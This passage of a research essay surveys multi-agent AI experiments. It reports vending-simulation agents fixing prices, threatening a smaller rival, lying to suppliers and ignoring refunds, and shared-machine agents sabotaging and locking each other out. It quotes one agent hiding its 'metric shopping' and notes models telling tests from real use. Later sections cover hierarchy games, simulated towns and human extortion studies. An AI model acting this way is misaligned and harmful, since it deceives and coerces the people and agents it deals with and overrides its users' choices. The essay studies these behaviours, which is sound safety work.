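Andon Labs saw the same kinds of deception and power-seeking in Opus 4.7 but found none of them in its successor, Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the newer model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one game it considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed the price agreement, accepted it and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

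It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they sold below the agreed price. In one message it warned a competitor, Eastport, that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that Eastport "would bleed out first". It then asked Eastport to restore its prices.

Andon Labs counts this as price-fixing, but it is also coercion by the definition used here. Opus 4.8 made a demand, stated the harm that would follow a refusal, and mentioned its reserves to show it could afford to follow through. If the baseline is the cartel's price, the threat is retaliation against a cheat, as in tit-for-tat. If the baseline is ordinary competition, two large sellers were threatening to ruin a smaller one for charging customers less. Ordinary competition seems the more appropriate baseline, since customers never agreed to the cartel.

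Claude Fable 5 followed in June. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it, as Mythos Preview had done, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

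In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even after adjusting for email volume, it sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

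Fable 5's written reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids easily detected conduct more than seriously harmful conduct, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

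### Eleven broken truces

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran six arena games with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six. TechRepublic reports that it also broke eleven truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. It invented competing offers when bargaining with suppliers, and in one run it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

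GPT-5.6 Sol broke fewer truces, but Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one betrayal. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a cent can matter a great deal. If three sellers charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns an average of about 22 cents per customer. A seller that undercuts the others and gets every customer earns 64 cents, so one day of betrayal earns nearly as much as three days of keeping the agreement. If the others would respond by cutting prices to cost for good, betrayal loses money unless the cartel was going to collapse within three days anyway. But an agent that has to finish ahead of its rivals still has a reason to betray them, because a single day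 of betrayal puts it in the lead even if nobody earns anything afterwards, and equal shares never would.

By contrast, no model colluded in the latest arena results, from September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four games between these three models, in which Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

All three still deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented one. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7, from xAI, lied to rivals as well as suppliers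 and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

### Collusion without threats

Both collusion and coercion occurred in these games. Sellers collude when they keep prices high together, so customers pay more. Collusion doesn't require coercion, because each seller can join for its own benefit.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests how easily language-model agents collude. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers choose their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, even two sellers should push the price down to about cost, since whoever charges more can gain by undercutting the other. But when the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote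 in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on explicit minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price, so matching alone doesn't prove collusion. Stronger evidence would be a price that stays well above cost, but Anthropic doesn't state how far above 10 the agents settled.

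Anthropic's reading is still plausible, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game gave a branch of their code the same name. Agents that think alike might each expect the others to keep prices high, and so keep their own high. Similarity can also hurt them. When Anthropic had agents play an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

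A ban on explicit agreements wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Fable 5 once openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Coercion enters when a seller doesn't want to join, or wants to leave, and another makes it costly to refuse:

| What happened | Collusion | Coercion |
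|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents matched prices they saw on a public board | Probably | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it | Only as a trick | No |
| Opus 4.8 threatened Eastport with a price war | Yes | Yes |
| The early Mythos Preview threatened to cut off a rival's supplies | Not necessarily | Yes |

GPT-5.6 Sol harmed its rivals by betraying them, but this was deception rather than coercion because it made no demand that they could have met to avoid the harm. Mythos Preview threatened its rival, and the threat would work just as well if the rival wanted to compete, so it didn't depend on the rival agreeing to a cartel.

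### Whether training caused it

Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the arena. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay by Will Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business and to training that made the model resist adversarial agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed both kinds of training for Opus 4.8.

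Anthropic's own statement, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, is narrower. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a long review of that document, quotes the passage. Anthropic says that training Opus 4.7 with a focus on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It therefore left this training out of Opus 4.8, which "did not show the same misaligned behaviors" in Vending-Bench.

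Saying that the training contributed to the behaviour leaves room for other causes. The passage also mentions dishonesty but not cartels or threats, and Andon Labs' results suggest that this omission matters. In Opus 4.8, the lies to suppliers and about refunds disappeared, but cartels only became less frequent, and the model still frequently threatened rivals with price wars. The claim that all of this behaviour disappeared is therefore wrong, although removing the training probably reduced the lying.

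Such training is probably not the only way to produce a cartel. Opus 4.6 behaved much the same way before Opus 4.7 existed, though Anthropic mentions Opus 4.7 only as an example and may have trained other models similarly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which other companies trained, also made and broke agreements. An agent that pursues profit, can email its competitors and has learned some economics has an obvious reason to suggest higher prices. Fable 5 began proposing cartels less than two weeks after Opus 4.8 came out, so whatever Anthropic had changed in Opus 4.8 didn't prevent this behavior in later models.

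Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5 makes a single cause look even less likely. Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers but still joined cartels, while Opus 5.5 refused every cartel but still deceived suppliers. If a general tendency to be ruthless caused both behaviors, they should usually increase or decrease together. A better guess is that models learn about lying in negotiations and about price-fixing separately, and that training can affect one without the other. Successive commercial models differ in many ways, so settling this would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in their business training.

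Removing the training also made Opus 4.8 easier to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers. Practice against dishonest agents had apparently taught Opus 4.7 both to resist exploitation and to exploit others, a trade-off that matters for any defence against coercion. Will Anderson expects stronger competitive training to produce more extreme behaviour. The extortion described in earlier sections gives some support for this, since agents there learned to exploit partners simply because it increased their reward.

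### Whether it paid

Opus 5 was the most persistent colluder in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol earned more. The two later groups of games make it possible to compare models that colluded with models that didn't. The table gives final balances:

| Model | Alone | In the arena | Difference | Cartels in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% | Proposed one and betrayed it |
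| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% | In every game |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | None |

Kimi K3 finished the July games with about $3,200. The single-player figures are averages over five or six runs, and the September arena figures over four games.

Every model earned less in the arena than when playing alone, as expected when customers can buy elsewhere. Earnings fell by the largest percentage for Opus 5, which colluded in every game, and by the smallest for Opus 5.5, which refused to collude. The two faced different rivals, so this doesn't prove that cartels backfire, but it also doesn't support the idea that they are necessary for success. The three models that avoided cartels in September finished with about $26,600 together, about 50% more than the three in July.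 Much of that increase probably came from more skilful models, since GPT-6 Sol also earned about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol when playing alone.

Refusing refunds made little difference to Opus 5's results. TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across its six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished about $400 ahead. If the $655 also covers all six games, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 per game.

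However, GPT-5.6 Sol did not deal honestly after proposing the $2.15 price, so GPT-5.5 is a better comparison. GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel in the June games and finished ahead of Fable 5, which had proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8, which joined cartels but never proposed one, also beat Fable 5.

There is much less evidence about coercion itself. Anthropic doesn't report balances for the games in which Mythos Preview used its supply threat, so it is unclear whether dictating a rival's prices was profitable. Opus 4.8 threatened price wars and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in its first arena test. But it also fell for scams, let its machine run empty and refused to lower the price of a Coke when sales stopped, any of which could explain the result.

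Akin's point about players judged against their competitors is one reason to expect threats to fail when agents compete for rank, because giving in usually helps the extortioner more than the target. A supply threat can still work if the target would fall even further behind without stock, which may be why the agent made its rival dependent first.

### What a simulated year can show

The agents knew, or often suspected, that the markets were simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* argues that the test is obviously a game and that lying to a supplier in it is like lying to another player in the board game Diplomacy. Its author would also play to win. Claude World reports that Andon Labs itself was not particularly concerned about Opus 4.6 for this reason, though it thought that training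 models to achieve goals, and not just to assist people, raised safety questions.

Fable 5 refused insurance fraud, and Opus 5.5 rejected cartels about thirty times while inventing prices for its suppliers. The simulated setting can't fully explain this pattern, because models that treated everything as a game would have no reason to avoid only some kinds of misconduct. It may still explain part of the pattern, and a model that would cheat simulated customers might be more careful with real ones.

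A model may also behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell real user sessions from synthetic recreations 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. In the arena, Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules". According to Andon Labs, it generally seemed to refuse out of fear of the consequences, while earlier models such as Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that refuses out of fear might not refuse in a market that nobody is monitoring.

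Scripted tests can also miss what happens in a long competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in the same month as the July games, called the model Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Opus 5 could score well on that audit and still join a cartel in every arena game. The document lists outside alignment testing by the UK AI Security Institute but none by Andon Labs.

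The instructions also matter. Telling an agent that it and its rivals will be shut down if they fall behind on profit encourages ruthless play. But the early Mythos Preview behaved more aggressively than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the same games, so the instructions weren't the only cause. In the SysAdmin experiment described earlier, threatening models with termination didn't noticeably increase power-seeking, although those agents had no competitors. TechRepublic also cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which explicit instructions not to coerce anyone reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A company might easily tell an agent to maximise profit and forget to add such an instruction.

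The small number of games weakens some findings more than others. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, which would happen less than 2% of the time if it had a 50% chance of colluding in each. Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four games, which would happen about 6% of the time with the same 50% chance, so this result would be weak evidence without its roughly thirty refusals. The rankings are less certain. Andon Labs gives uncertainties of between $1,300 and $2,100 for the single-player averages of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, several times the gap between the two models in the July arena.

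Andon Labs has since started a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In December 2026, its fifteen listed businesses had made twelve sales in total, and all were losing money. They ranged from same-day funeral programmes to custom portraits, and had no obvious shared supplies or customers that one could threaten to take from another.

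## Sabotage, lockout and hierarchy in shared environments

An agent in the vending arena could stop a rival only through prices or supplies, because it had no access to the rival's machine. Agents that share a computer can remove each other directly. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic studied how agents behave in this situation, after noticing similar behaviour in real use.

### Three agents and one program

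Each episode involved three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. All three could log in to a fourth machine that ran a Python program, and each had instructions to rewrite that program in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could replace the original, so at most one agent could complete its task. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

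Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, though those agents were only following their own instructions. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. They interfered with other agents' accounts and running programs, often automatically and repeatedly, and some disguised their code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

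- force, when one agent took away the others' access
- passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on
- truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic thinks these two models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

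In many of the truces, the agents left each other written apologies, cleaned up their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity while it had "behaved badly".

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this before agreeing to a truce, so the figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 avoided force. The agents were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and agree. Agents from three different companies might find a truce harder to reach.

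### Force instead of threats

Locking a rival out is force rather than a threat, because it leaves the rival no choice to make. Extortion would also have gained these agents little, since they only needed their rivals to stop, and a lockout achieved that without bargaining.

A lockout can lead to extortion, because an agent that has shut the others out controls something they need and can set terms for giving it back. Anthropic doesn't report any agent selling access in this way. But when an agent negotiates after a lockout, the others know what will happen if they refuse, so even a friendly truce may reflect which agent locked the others out first.

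The experiment is a clear case of control over others. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that its full administrator rights allowed it to revoke the rights of the other two. It called this "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable. Nobody had put any agent in charge, yet an agent with such rights could put itself in charge with a single action, whatever the quality of its code. By Oberman's measure of power, an agent whose rivals have such rights can guarantee itself very little even before a conflict starts, because a rival could shut it out at any moment.

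The set-up had no built-in hierarchy. The instructions created the conflict and the access rights made a lockout possible, but the models used those rights very differently. Since they all faced the same situation, the difference must come from their training. Ability alone doesn't explain it, because the Mythos models often reached truces even though they were good at locking others out. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

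### A contest with convenient rules

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest in which they would test how well the program performed in each language, and the agent with the best version would take over. In one, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, expected Rust to win and described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let them see this as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program.

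The Rust agent gained control by setting the terms of a decision that looked fair. Performance is a sensible thing to measure, but the agent chose the test for its likely result and hid that reason. This wasn't coercion, because the agent didn't threaten to make anyone worse off for refusing.

The losing agents' willingness to accept the result is also a problem. Each had a user who had asked for a particular language, perhaps because the staff who would maintain the program knew it, and a speed test doesn't measure that. All three agents treated the choice as theirs to make. Under Anthropic's definition, a contest that every agent accepts counts as a truce, and so does an episode in which the agents stop and ask a person. These outcomes differ greatly in how much control people keep, but the 98% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

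### Pecking orders learned from rewards

Reinforcement-learning agents had already formed hierarchies without any human text to copy. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on a version of Chicken, the game in which each player wants the other to give way. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other yields | Other fights |
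|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Fight | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In each episode the agents met in random pairs, and each saw only its opponent's identity. They learned to fight some opponents and yield to others. In most groups this produced a linear hierarchy, with one agent dominating all the others, a second dominating all but the first, and so on.

Chance alone could explain which agents ranked highest. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents and got 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways without a cycle, and 300 random draws from those rankings would give about 245 different ones.

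The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing one another. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random number, the weaker the dominance relationships became. Hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. When two trained agents joined four untrained ones, the newcomers mostly took over the ranks of the agents they had replaced, even in encounters with one another. The median match with the old hierarchy was 80%, compared with 50% by chance. The experienced agents enforced the hierarchy by fighting any newcomer that had replaced an agent they used to dominate, and a newcomer that fought back lost 10 points instead of 2.

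Dominance here is therefore an unannounced threat of the kind Christiano described. The subordinate has to yield or suffer a worse loss, and the threat is believable because fighting has become a habit. Carrying it out hurts both sides, as with Alice's button.

The agents therefore learned their hierarchy, but the rules pushed them towards one. The only stable combinations of fixed moves in Chicken are the two unequal ones, and agents that couldn't remember earlier rounds couldn't take turns. The agents themselves worked out who would yield to whom. A dominant agent had no authority over a subordinate, which could fight at any time, so "dominance" in this experiment means a pairwise advantage.

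### Deference copied from people

Language models may also learn hierarchy from their training text, which is full of bosses, judges and generals. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles of different status, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. The models then held conversations of up to 15 turns, in which one either tried to change the other's mind or made a request that the other ought to refuse.

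Persuaders with higher status were slightly more successful, as human psychology would suggest. With GPT-5, persuaders succeeded in 18.2% of conversations in the higher role and 15.7% in the lower role. Across the six models, higher status raised the success rate by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points and compliance with harmful requests by 2.0 to 3.7 points. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, and human reviewers disagreed with it in about a fifth of the cases they checked. Such errors would create a false gap between the roles only if they tended to favour the higher one.

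Nothing in the conversations rewarded deference, and the roles gave the higher-status agent no way to punish anyone. The models most likely learned to defer from human writing, though Vijjini and colleagues didn't trace the behaviour to particular training data. This deference is a concern when a model has to refuse harmful instructions from an agent that merely presents itself as senior.

### A king over a common pool

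*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) builds inequality into the rules of a game adapted from an experiment with human volunteers. Four players share a pool of money that starts at $120. In each of twelve rounds, they take what they want in steps of $3, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. A player earns a point for every $3 it takes, and all four also earn a quarter of a point for every dollar left behind. The pool can last indefinitely if the four together never take more than half of it in a round.

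In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. In the other three versions, three agents choose first and the fourth sees their choices before making its own. The table shows how much less often the pool lasted all twelve rounds than in the equal version, averaged over eleven models:

| Fourth agent | Its extra power | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
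| Boss | Chooses last, with the same $30 limit | 34.5% |
| King | Chooses last and may take everything left | 72.7% |
| King who reports | Also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 87.3% |

The greedy kings reduced their own earnings. Suppose the other three agents take $60 between them. A king that takes the remaining $60 earns 20 points and destroys the pool. A king that takes nothing earns 15 points and the pool refills, so it can earn 15 more in the next round and 180 over the game if the others keep taking the same amount. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool in the king version lasted one round in every run, and the four agents earned about 42 points in total, compared with 1,032 in the equal version. Even a king that had collected all 42 points would have earned far less than the 258 that each agent in the equal version averaged.

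Six models seemed to understand this when Borah questioned them in separate tests, each preferring a sustainable strategy to an immediate grab in more than nine questions out of ten. Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share of it (a correlation of −0.86). GPT-4o was the most restrained overall. Its pool survived all twelve rounds in every run of the king version. In the run that Borah describes in detail, the king took little until the final round, when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for.

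Kings that could report the size of the pool usually lied about it. The six models for which Borah gives figures made false reports in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the amount, which led the others to take less and left more for the king. The kings added deception to an unequal right, but they made no threats. The subordinate agents couldn't be coerced, because the king could take what it wanted.

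To check whether the models were acting out the part of a greedy king from literature, Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels and kept the rules the same. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed almost at once in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still survived in all five. The hierarchy was built into the rules, and its name made little difference, at least for these two models. In Vijjini and colleagues' conversations, the hierarchy existed only in the names, which changed results by only a few points. The two experiments measure different things, but together they suggest that designers should worry more about what an agent can do than about its title.

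Each model had only five runs in each version, and Borah set the models to give their most probable answers, so the runs probably resembled one another. Unlike many human communities, the agents also couldn't talk, punish the king or replace it. The results show how these models, which are older than the leading ones of late 2026, behave when authority is unchecked.

### Communities that value power

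In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' goals rather than their permitted actions. Their simulated community starts with three factories and 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Every day each resident picks a factory, receives an equal share of its output and uses about one unit of resources. A resident that runs out dies. Residents can also send messages, give resources away or attack one another.

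The rules for attacks favour the rich. If the attacker has $a$ units and the victim has $b$, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

An attack on an equally rich resident succeeds 50% of the time. An attacker with two units more than its victim succeeds 88% of the time, and one with two units less succeeds 12% of the time. A successful attacker kills the victim and takes everything it owned, which makes the next attack more likely to succeed, so a small difference in wealth can grow into a hierarchy. A failed attack has no effect, so attacking carries almost no risk.

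The researchers then gave residents short statements of what they cared about, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. The statement for power was an instruction to pursue authority and dominance. Across the runs, it had a correlation of 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. It also had a correlation of 0.67 with cooperation, perhaps because some power-seeking residents formed alliances to defend themselves while they attacked others.

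Communities that valued power stayed smaller. In a test with 15 residents, Zhang and colleagues gave the statement valuing power to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. The population did worse as the share rose, and changed most sharply somewhere between one half and three quarters. Residents told to reject power enforced equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand, and their numbers kept declining. Telling residents to reject benevolence did more damage and could make the population collapse quickly.

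One resident in the records demanded resources from another, was refused, and attacked. This had all four parts of a threat, but residents have little reason to make threats under these rules. A resident strong enough to threaten another can usually take everything by force, risks nothing if it fails, and has no further use for the victim. Extortion would probably be more common if attackers stood to lose something, or if victims were more useful alive.

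Zhang and colleagues describe the threats and deception as emergent because their statements named values but no particular tactics. The tactics did come from the model, which presumably learned them from human text, but the goal of dominating came from the prompt and the means came from the rules. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model will follow an instruction to seek power, and of what happens to a community when many members do. It can't show how often a model would develop that goal by itself. GPT-5 labelled the behaviour, and the researchers found no errors in the 30 samples they checked. A second model, from Mistral, gave similar results at the population level.

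### Simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each, which the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. In the experiments so far, researchers gave the agents either conflicting goals or unequal power, but Emergence AI gave them neither. Its agents had different jobs but equal rights, and needed to earn energy to stay alive. They could use more than 120 tools, visit about 40 places and pass laws with a 70% vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, among other things, but the agents had tools for all three.

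Four of the towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth on a mixture of the four. The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary of the study:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

Grok's agents committed about 46 crimes a day, the same rate as Gemini's, but their total was modest because their town died out in about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

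In the table, all of Claude's agents survived without committing crimes, while all of Grok's died despite committing them. These results don't support the headline of a September 2026 Live Science news report, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which suggests that need drove the agents to crime. The report also gives the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But Grok's town was violent within days, so time can't be the whole explanation either.

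The different outcomes under the same rules suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but each row comes from a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the general pattern held, though the numbers varied. Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models. The designers also supplied a tool for each crime, so the agents didn't invent their crimes. Akkil and colleagues found that Gemini's agents sustained elaborate shared stories with no basis in the town's state, so some of the violence may have been role-play drawn from fiction.

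The count includes only punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues also define a category for blackmail and coercion, such as demanding a vote with the words "or else", but they haven't yet measured it systematically, so Claude's town could have had uncounted threats. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. That might reflect real agreement, or a habit of agreeing that would make the agents easy to lead.

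The town's laws also let agents delete another agent if 70% of the votes were in favor. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal. No agent could delete another alone, but any group that could reliably win 70% of the votes would have had that power over everyone else.

In the mixed town, agents running on Claude turned to intimidation and theft. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its neighbours. The agents may have done so, or they may have been retaliating, like tit-for-tat players who cooperate with one another until defectors arrive. The researchers could test this by moving the Claude agents back to a peaceful town with their memories intact. With nobody provoking them, they should stop if they had only been retaliating, but might go on stealing if they had learned a new norm.

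The mixed town's crime count also levelled off at 352. According to Emergence AI, it stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died, which left few to commit crimes or suffer from them. This is a simpler explanation than the one Akkil and colleagues suggest, that the agents may have developed some restraint of their own.

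## How coercion can be resisted, and at what cost

A player who cares only about its own score does best to give in to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, but people often refuse. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them who or what the opponent was. Each point was worth ten euro cents. Thirty students faced extortioners, with extortion factors of 1.5 or 3, and the other thirty faced generous strategies.

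The extortioners outscored the students, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs. If the student had always cooperated, the stronger extortioner would have averaged 37.3 cents a round and the student 19.1. The program actually averaged 19.2, and the student about 12.8. By not cooperating fully, the students gave up roughly 6 cents a round and cost the program 18.

Students cooperated with extortionate programs in 34% of rounds and with generous programs in 68%, so the generous programs earned over 18% more. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated. Slow learning can't fully explain this, because the two kinds of program were equally complex and rewarded cooperation about equally. The choice that pays a student best is also the fairest with a generous program, but it produces the most unequal result with an extortionate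 one. More than half the students said equality had influenced their decisions.

Holding back works as discipline only if the other side can change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. The table shows which program earned more:

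| | Students knew it was a computer | Students didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No clear difference | Generous |
| 500 rounds | Extortioner (2.94 points to 2.26) | Generous |

In the long games, students who knew they were playing a computer cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points a round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. If so, people might resist an AI agent less than they would resist a person who behaved the same way, and telling them that it is an AI could weaken their resistance further.

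### When there is a prize for winning

Resistance to coercion can also fail between people. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play 49 rounds in pairs. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead. In others, either player could win it, and the remaining pairs had no such bonus.

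| | No bonus | One player eligible | Both eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round before the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

When only one player was eligible for the bonus, ten of the eighteen eligible players won it. The partners of extortionate players often defected in protest, but this didn't make the extortioners more cooperative. Most of the sole eligible players returned cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Their behaviour cost them money in the game itself, and only the bonus made it worthwhile. The bonus was about two thirds of what a player would earn from 49 rounds of mutual cooperation.

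Becks and Milinski classified players as extortioners partly by whether they had finished 10% ahead, and they acknowledge that these players only approximated the mathematical strategy. The fall in cooperation doesn't depend on that classification, and it suggests that an agent rewarded for beating its rivals, like the vending arena agents told that only the most profitable would survive, may keep coercing others even when their resistance lowers its payoff.

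D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their other games, attempts at extortion ended cooperation.

### A player that doesn't bend

The students' resistance was a matter of temperament, but a program can build it into its strategy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner facing it earns less the more it demands. Generous strategies have this property. Suppose X extorts with a factor of $\chi$, while Y uses a generous strategy with a factor of $\chi'$. Each player enforces its own straight line:

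$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1), \qquad 3 - s_Y = \chi'\,(3 - s_X).$$

Both equations have to hold, so the payoffs must lie where the lines cross. Solving for X's payoff gives

$$s_X = 1 + \frac{2\chi(\chi'-1)}{\chi\chi'-1},$$

which falls as $\chi$ rises. With the generous strategy used earlier, for which $\chi' = 3$, the averages are:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner earns | Generous player earns |
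|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

An extortioner that adjusts its extortion factor to earn more will lower it until the split is even. Until then, the generous player loses more than the extortioner does. A stricter strategy puts more pressure on the extortioner. Tit-for-tat, the strictest, holds any extortioner to 1 point a round but also earns only 1 point itself.

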